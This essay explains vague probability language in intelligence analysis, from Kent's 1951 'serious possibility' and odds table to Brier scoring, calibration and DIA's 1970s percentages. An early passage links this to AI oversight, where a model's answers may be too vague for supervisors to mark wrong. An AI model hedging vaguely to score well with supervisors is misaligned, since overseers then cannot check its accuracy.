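# Vague probability language in intelligence analysis and punditry, and what it shows about supervising AI

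## Why a vague forecast cannot be marked right or wrong

Vague probability language states how likely something is without giving a number, using phrases such as "possible", "may well" and "a fair chance". Intelligence analysts use it in assessments for governments, and pundits use it to predict wars, elections and recessions. Specialists call these expressions "words of estimative probability". In 1951, Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" meant very different odds by it.

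Vague wording causes misunderstandings and makes a forecast impossible to grade. If an analyst writes that a coup is possible, the analyst is not wrong whether or not the coup happens. Nobody can then work out how good the analyst is, or whether a new method of analysis improves on an old one.

The same problem now arises with AI models, because people ask them questions whose answers supervisors cannot verify. A supervisor who can only check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other may give good marks to a model whose answers are too vague to be marked right or wrong.

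### Probability, event, deadline and condition

A forecast can be vague about its probability, the event it predicts, its deadline or any condition attached to it. Many forecasts are vague about several of these.

The most familiar kind of vague forecast states its probability in vague words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how, in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to review a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30 percent, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the odds to be favourable. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an article from the forecasting organisation Good Judgment, draws on a workshop poll in which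 participants put "a fair chance" anywhere from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60. Some intelligence reports are vaguer still, using only an estimative verb such as "we assess" or "we judge", which marks a statement as a judgment but doesn't indicate how likely it is.

The forecast event can be just as unclear. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) quotes a 2006 forecast by Stratfor, a company that sells intelligence analysis, that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". If the two sides had signed a settlement, one reader could have said that Iran had backed down, another that its opponents had, and a third that the deal let everyone claim success. They could still have disagreed if Stratfor had given a number instead of "likely".

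"Eventually" is a problem too, since a forecast with no deadline cannot be proved wrong while the event may still happen. In a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that forecasters who leave out the time frame are usually not being dishonest. They rely on a rough shared sense of the period, which people forget as time passes. Forecasts with dates can also be hard to judge. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, imagine an expert who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the five-year period but still much closer to the truth than most colleagues.

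Conditions such as "if trends continue" give a forecaster another way to avoid being marked wrong. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, invented a typical example, a forecast that China "might eventually fissure into regional fiefdoms", but only if its leaders fail to manage several trade-offs "deftly" and world growth stalls for "a protracted period". If China holds together, the forecaster can reply that its leaders were deft enough. A clear condition avoids that argument, but it can leave the forecast untested. If an analyst predicts what will follow from a policy and the government never adopts the policy, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

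### Rewriting a forecast until someone can score it

Take an invented sentence of the usual kind, and repair one part at a time.

| Part repaired | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| None | If present trends continue, the country may face instability in the coming period. |
| Event | If present trends continue, the government may declare a state of emergency in the capital in the coming period. |
| Deadline | If present trends continue, the government may declare a state of emergency in the capital between 1 January and 31 December 2027. |
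| Condition | If the statistics office reports annual inflation above 20 percent for December 2026, the government may declare a state of emergency in the capital between 1 January and 31 December 2027. |
| Probability | If the statistics office reports annual inflation above 20 percent for December 2026, there is a 70 percent chance that the government will declare a state of emergency in the capital between 1 January and 31 December 2027. |

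The last version still needs resolution criteria, the rules that define in advance what will count as the event. They should specify whether an emergency in one district of the capital counts, and which publication will be used to determine whether the government declared it. They should also state that the forecast lapses without a score if inflation is 20 percent or lower. Tetlock and Mellers describe a check for this clarity called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of it means.

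Forecasting tournaments depend on questions of this sort. Participants give numerical probabilities for many questions, and organisers rank the participants by score. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) lists one question from a US government tournament: "Will North Korea test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015?" The question has an exact deadline and no conditions, but somebody still has to decide what range counts as long.

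A vague forecast can lose some of its meaning when it is made precise enough to check. A state of emergency is only one form of instability, and the country could slide into months of rioting without one. People who had written forecasting documents made a similar complaint to Lehner and colleagues. They argued that "backing down" captures in two words the important idea that a party accepts less than it wanted, which a checkable event may miss. A forecaster can recover part of the lost meaning by asking several precise questions about the same broad development, but this takes more work.

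### The Brier score

Once a forecast has a number and a clear event, scoring it is simple arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens.

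The measure comes from a paper on weather forecasting, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worried that scoring systems led forecasters to work on their score instead of the weather, by "hedging" or "playing the system". For example, if a weather service counted only correct forecasts of "rain" or "no rain", a forecaster in a dry place would score well by saying "no rain" every day. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything except what they believed.

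Squaring the gap achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* and announces *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the announcement. The second is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they move apart, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. The table shows the expected scores for a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent.

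| Announced probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Retreating to 50 percent worsens this forecaster's score exactly as much as exaggerating to 90 percent. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as these.

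### Calibration, and what one outcome can prove

A low score on a single forecast may be bad luck, because one outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner recall a prediction market, an exchange where people bet on events, that gave a 75 percent chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld it, and a New York Times journalist declared the forecast wrong. But the market had also implied a 25 percent chance that the law would stand, and events with a 25 percent chance happen often.

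Many outcomes together can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70 percent of the events to which they give a 70 percent probability should occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 100 such forecasts about unrelated events, between about 61 and 79 will nearly always come true. If only 50 do, bad luck is not a believable explanation. Forecasts about connected events are a weaker test, because a single surprise can change many of the outcomes, as with ten questions about the same war.

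Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored about 0.10. The difference comes from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

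### Uncertain forecasts and vague forecasts

A forecast near 50 percent can be a way of avoiding commitment, as people often assume, but that is a different fault from vagueness. "There is a 50 percent chance of a state of emergency this year" is uncertain, but its meaning is clear. If a forecaster gives 50 percent to a hundred different events and eighty of them happen, anyone can see that the forecaster was badly calibrated. If the forecaster had only called each event "possible", as in "A state of emergency is possible this year", the results could not show whether the forecasts were good, because "possible" is consistent with eighty of the events happening or none.

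A 50 percent forecast can also rest on excellent grounds. Friedman and colleagues point out that most people would say, with high confidence, that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Intelligence agencies use the term "analytic confidence" for how sound the basis of a judgment is, which is separate from how likely the event is.

A forecaster who says 50 percent on every question, regardless of the evidence, is being noncommittal in clear language. Scoring can reveal this, but only by comparison, as when another forecaster answers the same questions and averages 0.15, a lower (better) score than the constant 0.25. A forecast of "possible" can't be scored, and memory is a poor substitute. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as having meant a low probability when the event fails to happen and a high one when it does.

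### Why forecasters write vaguely

Forecasters may be vague because vagueness protects them from blame. Tetlock and Mellers describe how critics attacked US intelligence agencies both for failing to foresee the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and for seeing weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. They argue that an agency open to blame for either kind of error does best to make its estimates as informative as it honestly can, but also as hard to falsify as it can get away with. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, makes the same case about pundits, who keep their credibility when events surprise them because they describe vivid scenarios without stating the likelihood, the conditions or the time frame.

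Forecasters themselves give other reasons for being vague. Some say they cannot put a probability on a coup or the collapse of a state because each is a unique event, with no table of past cases to base it on. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that on some matters "we simply do not know". Others fear false precision. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading intelligence textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and an official US explanation that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

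Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the worry about rigor. If analysts mean something as broad as "between 10 and 70 percent", they can write that, and the reader will know how imprecise the judgment is. They take the point about unique events more seriously. They reply that a probability can express a degree of belief as well as a frequency, and that an agency finds out how much its analysts know by scoring many such beliefs. That is a good reply, but it does not prove that the people who argue against numbers on these grounds are hiding something, since they may sincerely believe a bad argument.

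The last, more ordinary explanation is that words come more easily than numbers. Most people find it natural to say that a guest will probably be late and odd to say that the chance is 70 percent, even though they may prefer to receive a number when someone else is forecasting. The Bay of Pigs memorandum seems to fit this explanation. Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said that he and his colleagues had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as meaning "not too good", which suggests they thought they had been clear.

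All of these motives can contribute to one vague sentence, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which of them did. But they should lead to different behaviour. A forecaster who writes vaguely out of habit should be willing to give a number when asked, while one who fears blame should become more evasive when someone starts checking forecasts against what happened.

### Outcome and process accountability

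How much forecasters have to fear depends on what their superiors judge. Under outcome accountability, superiors judge forecasters by the accuracy of their forecasts. Under process accountability, they judge them by whether they followed approved methods, such as describing the quality of their sources and considering alternative explanations. Chang and colleagues also describe hybrid systems, in which superiors judge both.

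Tetlock and Mellers, in their chapter on accountability, set out the case for judging analysts by their process rather than their results. It is unfair to punish analysts for events nobody could have foreseen, and people who answer for results learn to manipulate them. Division managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on yearly earnings growth, produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them. Analysts could do something similar by taking on easy questions. A warning may also turn out wrong because a government acted on it and prevented the event. Defenders of outcome accountability answer that rough measures of accuracy are far better than none, and that approved methods can become rituals, with analysts putting their effort into looking rigorous.

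When Tetlock and Mellers wrote, US intelligence already leaned towards judging analysis by its process more than its accuracy. A 2007 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, listed eight standards for analysis. Seven were about things like sourcing, logic and the proper expression of uncertainty. The other was to make accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes difficult to establish. A reviewer can check sourcing and logic even if every forecast in a report is vague, but can check accuracy only if some outcome could have counted against the forecasts.

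## The CIA's "serious possibility" of 1951 and Sherman Kent's table of odds

The phrase that Kent's colleagues understood so differently came from an estimate about Yugoslavia. The country's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, had broken with Stalin in 1948, and by early 1951 the Soviet satellite states on its borders were building up their armies. Officials in Washington wanted to know whether an invasion was coming. In March the US intelligence agencies answered in National Intelligence Estimate 29-51 (also known as NIE-29), a joint judgment of all the agencies for senior officials. The CIA's Office of National Estimates drafted such estimates, a board of senior analysts revised them, and the heads of the agencies approved the final text. Kent was the board's vice-chairman.

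The analysts changed their wording several times. In a draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951) dated 13 February, they wrote that the possibility of an attack on Yugoslavia "cannot be overlooked" and that recent signs "neither prove nor disprove" an intention to attack. In the CIA's draft of 20 February, an attack "must be considered a serious possibility", which the CIA's suggested revision of 2 March changed to "a real possibility". The published estimate of 20 March went back to "serious": "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". None of the versions gave odds, so nobody can tell from them whether the analysts had become more worried or were only editing for style.

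The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a paper from about May 1951, reproduces the rest of the conclusion. In it, the analysts listed three views that Soviet leaders might hold but did not indicate which they thought most likely. The leaders might expect a satellite attack to succeed without drawing in the West, they might expect Western support for Tito to make an attack costly and risk a general war, or they might be ready for a general war anyway.

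A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, and each had a different figure in mind, from 20 to 80 percent.

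Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, found this more disturbing than the chairman's misreading, because the board members had worked on the text together and still had not understood one another. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on sentences that its members understood differently.

The discovery did not change the wording. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which the agencies published on 4 May, listed new developments such as the arrival of Soviet heavy equipment and the movement of Bulgarian units towards the Yugoslav border. It said these gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion, and it repeated the phrase "serious possibility". A reader could have taken "added emphasis" to mean either that an attack had become more likely or that the odds were the same and the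 analysts now had better evidence for them, which is a change in analytic confidence.

### One sentence, scored at 20 and at 80 percent

No invasion came. In January 1952 the agencies were still assessing the danger, in the CIA's *Probable Developments in Yugoslavia and the Likelihood of Attack upon Yugoslavia* (1952). The 1951 sentence stated the event and the deadline clearly enough to score, but it gave no probability. Kent asked the people who had agreed on the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers give very different Brier scores.

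| Probability in mind | Score, since no attack came | Score if an attack had come |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest board member) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 65% (Kent) | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 80% (highest board member) | 0.64 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.04 is very good, and 0.64 is much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent. Yet all of these people had approved the same forecast. Whatever happened in 1951, some of them could have truthfully said they had expected it, and the published sentence would have been consistent with their claim.

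Yugoslavia was a single case, so the scores do not prove that the member who thought of 20 percent was the board's best analyst. But if each member had written down a number for every estimate, the office could have begun to find out whose judgment was better.

### Kent's table

Kent wanted analysts to decide what kind of statement they were making before they chose a word for it. His example is an officer describing what a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed. The officer can report as a fact that there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. He can judge that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because all the aircraft on it are military and the buildings look like those of other bases. That evidence makes him perhaps 90 percent certain. He can also judge that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways, but nobody can know this, since its leaders may not have decided.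 Kent thought the most important passages in intelligence reports were mostly judgments of these two kinds.

Kent and Foster tried to give such judgments a fixed vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases that seemed to express 11 different degrees of probability, then attached odds to each. Kent writes that they saw their mistake at once. The analysts' evidence was too poor to support such fine distinctions, and even when it was good enough, readers would not have recovered the exact odds from the words. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands between certainty and impossibility.

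| Phrase | Central odds | Margin, give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The table has gaps, such as having no phrase for a 15 percent chance, but it would have exposed the disagreement over Yugoslavia. Kent's 65 percent falls under "probable", while the lowest member's 20 percent falls under "probably not". Somebody on the board would have objected to either phrase, so the members would have had to argue about the odds before publication.

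Kent also worried about how readers would interpret the lower bands. A 30 percent chance of something dangerous deserves a policymaker's attention, but "improbable" makes it sound negligible. He suggested telling readers that analysts who called an event unlikely still saw about a one-in-four chance of it. His example was an attempt by Fidel Castro to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane.

Verbs caused another problem, because by 1964 Kent's list of accepted synonyms for "probable" included "we believe" and "we estimate". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which no writer intends. Kent accepted that analysts added "we believe" because "it is likely" felt too confident on its own. He proposed that "likely" alone should express the odds.

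### "Possible" without an adjective

Kent left "possible" out of the five bands and reserved it for events to which analysts could not assign any odds. If ten horses are at the starting gate, he wrote, it is possible that any of them will win, "even the one with three legs". There is evidence for saying more than that at a racetrack, but intelligence analysts often have none, and may know only that an important event is neither certain nor impossible. Kent thought they should then write "possible" and stop, in the hope that policymakers would make some plans in case it happened. He warned that this would fail if analysts dulled their readers with many trivial possibilities.

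This led to what Kent called his first rule, that "possible" must never take a modifier. Analysts were not to write "barely possible", "a distinct possibility" or "a serious possibility". The rule also covered substitutes such as "may", "might" and "could", so it excluded "may well". Kent recognised that people often use "possible" in ordinary speech for low odds, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Adding an adjective like "serious" suggests higher odds, but readers can't tell how much higher. That may be why the Policy Planning Staff read the Yugoslav estimate as they did.

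The rule shows when an analyst is declining to give odds, but it does not make the forecast easier to grade. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis 2002) reports Kent's view that "may" and "could" told readers only that the odds were above 0 and below 100 percent, and that analysts should avoid judgments that nothing could falsify. In his essay, Kent allows such a judgment when no estimate can be made. But an analyst who could give odds and prefers not to can use the same words, and a reader cannot tell the difference.

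### Poets and mathematicians

Some of Kent's colleagues disliked the whole idea. He called them "poets", admitted that he meant this with some disapproval, and counted himself among the "mathematicians". Davis recounts that R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, complained to him that phrases such as "a 2-to-1 chance" were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied, in Davis's cleaned-up version, that he would "rather be a bookie than a [blank-blank] poet".

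One of the poets told Kent that his artificial definitions gave language "a bogus precision". The poets also defended phrases like "may well". An analyst might write that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev "may well have had in the back of his mind" some plan. The evidence would not support "probably", they argued, but "well" showed that the analyst leaned towards the idea, and deleting it would lose that information. Kent answered that the writer was hinting at odds without stating them, which he called fudging. The poets invited him to write something without fudging.

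The poets were right that a weak leaning is worth reporting, but an analyst can report it as odds. Readers can tell how weak it is more easily from "about 40 percent" than from "may well". The charge of bogus precision is also harder to sustain against Kent's table, where "probable" covers a range of 24 percentage points.

The poets' best argument was that probably as many poets read intelligence as write it, and a poet who reads "probable" will not notice that the author means 75 percent, give or take 12. A writer may therefore succeed in conveying a general impression but fail to convey exact shades of probability, however carefully chosen. Kent accepted that this was true, but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it".

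This is a strong objection to defining words but a weaker one to using numbers. Readers have to remember that "probable" means about 75 percent, but they already know what "75 percent" means. Kent knew that odds could be given in a bookmaker's figures or in rougher verbal equivalents, and Smith's complaint suggests that some of the office's papers used figures. In his essay, though, Kent asked analysts to express their key judgments in words from the table, which left those judgments open to the poets' objection.

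### The "lurking weasel" and the estimate nobody can make

Kent suspected that analysts used vague phrases partly to avoid responsibility, and not only as a matter of taste. Under the heading "The Lurking Weasel", he describes how analysts handle estimates that are difficult but not impossible, which he considered the usual kind. He writes that people hate the moment of decision and find many ways to put it off. Analysts look, "consciously or subconsciously", for an expression that seems to convey something definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility" or at least distances them from the judgment. His first example is the family of phrases that includes "serious possibility".

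Kent criticizes several other expressions. Analysts who write that something "appears" or "seems" to be so don't say to whom it appears so. "Suggests" and "indicates" have the same fault, and analysts who use them seldom explain how strong the suggestion is. "Reportedly" is the worst, because the reports analysts handle every day range from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense. He also objects to sentences in which the Soviets "fear" a consequence or "risk" a danger. An analyst who writes that the Soviets are taking a risk has made a judgment about how they see the odds, but implies it instead of stating it. In the Yugoslav sentence, the analysts used two of these expressions when they wrote that the extent of military preparations "indicates" that an attack should be considered a "serious possibility".

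Kent's testimony about blame as a motive is valuable because he had directed the Office of National Estimates since 1952 and was writing about his own profession in a classified journal. But it is one man's interpretation, offered 13 years after the Yugoslav estimate, and he gives no evidence that anyone on the board chose "serious possibility" to protect themselves. The board members gave him odds when he asked, as we would expect if they had written vaguely out of habit. However, he was a colleague asking after publication, when a number committed them to nothing.

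The vagueness may also have helped the board agree, even if nobody planned it. Members who put the odds anywhere from 20 to 80 percent could all accept a phrase that none of them had defined, and the estimate could go out on time.

Kent admitted that some estimates cannot honestly be made, and he put much of the fault on the readers. Analysts were not allowed to write "It is impossible to estimate such and such". If they tried, their superiors asked what they were paid for, or used flattery and threats. Kent imagined an official who needed to know how many long-range missiles China would have in mid-1970, and of what type. The official says that nobody expects the analysts to be accurate, but they are the experts, and if they refuse he will have to ask people who know less.

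Analysts then did the best they could, sometimes writing that a situation would probably continue "but only if" various conditions held, without estimating whether they would. At other times they avoided the word "estimate" and called the document a set of assumptions for planning. In one case the office had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text explaining how unreliable they were.

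The Yugoslav case involved some of this honest ignorance. The US Air Force's *D/I. USAF Comments on NIE-29/1* (1951) reported that Yugoslavia's delegate to the United Nations had told an American ambassador that his own government was "unable to make a firm estimate of the Soviet intentions". If the government under threat could not tell, the CIA could hardly be certain. Kent still had odds of 65 to 35 in mind, which shows that a person can be very unsure what will happen and have a rough probability to report.

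### Wark's survey of 303 officials

Kent's evidence for the confusion came from one conversation with a reader and from questioning his own board. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay in 1964, reports a larger survey. Wark sent questionnaires to intelligence offices in the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a shorter version to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied.

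The first part listed 41 expressions. For each one, analysts chose a probability from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, or marked "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20 percent marked "Not Applicable". For example, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50 percent, so a consensus required at least 70 percent of the answers to lie between 40 and 60. Only 16 of the 41 expressions met both conditions.

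| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Policy officers' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| May | 50% | not asked | 73% | not asked |
| We believe | 70% | 70% | 55% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |

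Analysts largely agreed on what "probably" meant, and their most common answer was 75 percent, the figure Kent had given it. They agreed much less on "serious possibility." Fewer than half came within 10 percentage points of the most common answer, and the answers had two separate peaks. In effect, Wark found among hundreds of officials the same disagreement that Kent had found on his board.

The apparent agreement that "may" means an even chance partly reflects how Wark recorded the answers. When respondents marked a range, he entered its average. He notes that Kent's own meaning for "possible", anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, would have been recorded as 50 percent. Some respondents who seemed to agree about "may" could therefore have meant that it gives no odds at all.

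Policy officers tended to assign the words lower probabilities than analysts did. Their most common answer for "undoubtedly" was 90 percent, against the analysts' 100, and for "highly likely" it was 80 against 90. The pattern is less consistent than Wark claims, because the two groups gave the same most common answer for several expressions, including "almost certainly", "good chance" and "unlikely". For "serious possibility" the policy officers' figure was higher, the reverse of what had happened in 1951, but answers varied too much within each group for the difference to mean much.

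Wark also tested some expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed. The most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the expressions alone, which weakens the claim that their meaning depends entirely on context. Words for time were less clear. When asked about "the next few years", 19 percent of respondents chose two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five.

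Only one of the 303 respondents said that no number suited any of the expressions. Wark concluded that the vast majority of intelligence officials thought it legitimate to treat such words as quantities. He conceded that people who disapproved had probably not returned the form, so his survey can't show how many poets there were. He also had no control over how the offices filled in the questionnaires, so colleagues could have compared answers. These weaknesses would tend to exaggerate agreement, which makes the disagreement over "serious possibility" and "possibly" more convincing.

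### The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance"

By the usual account, the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" of success at the Bay of Pigs meant about 30 percent, the centre of "probably not" on Kent's table. If they had used Kent's vocabulary, they would have told Kennedy that the plan would probably not succeed, which he could hardly have mistaken for encouragement. Officials also had no known consensus on what "fair chance" meant. Wark's list did not include it, though it did include "good chance", which most respondents put near 70 percent.

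The story is less certain than it sounds because it depends on what people remembered much later. The chiefs wrote down "fair chance" in 1961, but for the 30 percent figure, and for what the memorandum's author, David Gray, had meant, Friedman and colleagues rely on a 1979 book by the journalist Peter Wyden. Wyden found Gray in 1977 "still severely troubled" that he had not insisted on figures. By then Gray had known for 16 years that the invasion had failed, and Lehner and colleagues warned that a forecaster in this situation is likely to remember "fair chance" as having meant a low probability. Gray may well be right about what the chiefs believed, but the memorandum gives no figure to confirm it.

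### Why the CIA did not adopt the table

CIA officers showed Kent's table on slides when they lectured at military colleges, some people pinned it to their office walls, and a retired general, Washington Platt, printed a version in a 1957 book. Admirers wanted it on the inside back cover of every National Intelligence Estimate. But many others laughed at it, and some important officials never bothered to find out what it was. The colleagues Kent called poets attacked it. Foster, his only firm ally, left early on. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and instead nagged colleagues one at a time, which he called a guerrilla strategy.

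Kent came to think that a glossary would have been impractical even if no one had opposed it. Five phrases were too few for readable prose, so analysts needed synonyms, and the list kept growing. "Highly likely" and "virtually certain" joined "almost certain", and "we doubt" came to mean "probably not". A table with all of them would have been too big for the back cover and needed constant revision.

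Other intelligence groups had already defined the same words in their own ways. Aerial photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain". Military attachés graded reports on a scale with "possibly true" in the middle. Even people who agreed with Kent that the words needed fixed definitions would have had to give up their own to adopt his.

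Nobody had the authority to make them do so. Kent directed the office that drafted the estimates, but the heads of the agencies approved the final text, and the director of the CIA presided over their meetings. General Walter Bedell Smith, who held that post in 1951, and his successor Allen Dulles sometimes wrote changes by hand on yellow paper. Kent asked who would tell the two men that their wording was not permissible.

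Analysts kept using a much looser vocabulary than Kent's in their estimates. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined 50 expressions in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with over 700 uses. Some of these may have been part of phrases such as "will probably", but "will" on its own meant 100 percent to most of the people Wark surveyed. In 1964 Kent could only ask his colleagues to choose from his five categories and to make each judgment "unmistakably ours". Military intelligence later adopted his table, and US agencies began to print official scales of probability words after the Iraq war.

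## The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages in the 1970s

Kent's most willing followers were in the armed forces. One of them, Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, had worked in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, and in 1974 he became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US Department of Defense. In *If the Weatherman Can*, the historian James Marchio (2014) quotes Kent's recollection that DIA under Graham printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates and used the vocabulary "rigorously" in the text.

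However, DIA changed the bands. Marchio's 2026 book *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* reproduces the version in *Soviet Support for Wars of Liberation*, a DIA memorandum from September 1975.

| DIA's phrase | DIA's range | Kent's range for the nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Near certainty | 90–99% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 60–90% | 63–87% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Improbable | 10–40% | 20–40% |
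| Near impossibility | 1–10% | 2–12% |

Unlike Kent's bands, DIA's had no gaps between them, but "improbable" covered any chance from 10 to 40 percent. DIA also reserved "may" and "might" for the lower ranges of likelihood, although the analysts in Wark's survey had most often put "may" at 50 percent. A few months after this memorandum, DIA began printing percentages in the text of some reports.

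### What the Pentagon objected to

The demand for numbers came from people who read intelligence reports. In 1971 President Nixon, unhappy with their quality, ordered the agencies to improve the reports and set up a committee of the National Security Council to represent readers. A leading member was Andrew Marshall, who worked for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In June 1973 Marshall wrote to the head of DIA and other senior officials that the current ways of conveying uncertainty were "unsatisfactory". He enclosed a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describing other methods, most of them quantitative. An official who reviewed intelligence reports for the Director of Central Intelligence commented that the agencies had been discussing the problem for more than ten years and had tried some experiments, but that the results were "not thus far impressive".

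The Defense Department pressed hardest for figures on uncertainty. In December 1973 Albert Hall, one of its assistant secretaries, asked for better figures on the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet missiles' characteristics, such as their accuracy. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the right method depended on the kind of judgment. An estimate of a missile's accuracy can come with a margin of error, but a forecast that a government will fall needs a probability. In 1974 DIA's director, Vice Admiral Vincent de Poix, proposed that the agencies form a joint group on the subject, chaired by DIA. Colby did not want a new body, but he encouraged DIA to take the lead in areas where it had already done some work.

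The most persistent critics were Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense who later became deputy secretary, and Anthony Cordesman, whose office evaluated intelligence reports for the Secretary of Defense. In May 1975 Cordesman sent a list of complaints on Ellsworth's behalf. He wrote that reports often did not state the limits of the available intelligence, describe the analysts' methods, or separate conclusions based on intelligence from those that merely seemed reasonable. He also complained that they did not describe or quantify the uncertainty in their data and conclusions, or list the evidence behind a conclusion. In October he added that "consumers have no way of knowing the reliability of the data they are given".

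Only one of Cordesman's six complaints was about numbers. The others were mostly about the basis for a judgment, which is closer to analytic confidence than to probability. A percentage could express how likely an attack was, but he also wanted to know whether the analyst had based that figure on an intercepted order or a hunch.

### The CIA's Bayesian handbook

Colby had told Hall that the CIA was experimenting with Bayesian analysis for its more subjective judgments. This is a method for revising a probability as evidence arrives. The analyst starts with the odds of an event, then judges how much more likely each new piece of evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not:

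new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst then learns from a report that the neighbouring army has cancelled all leave, and thinks the cancellation is three times as likely if an invasion is coming as if one is not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. A colleague who disagrees can say whether they dispute the starting odds or how strongly the cancelled leave suggests an invasion.

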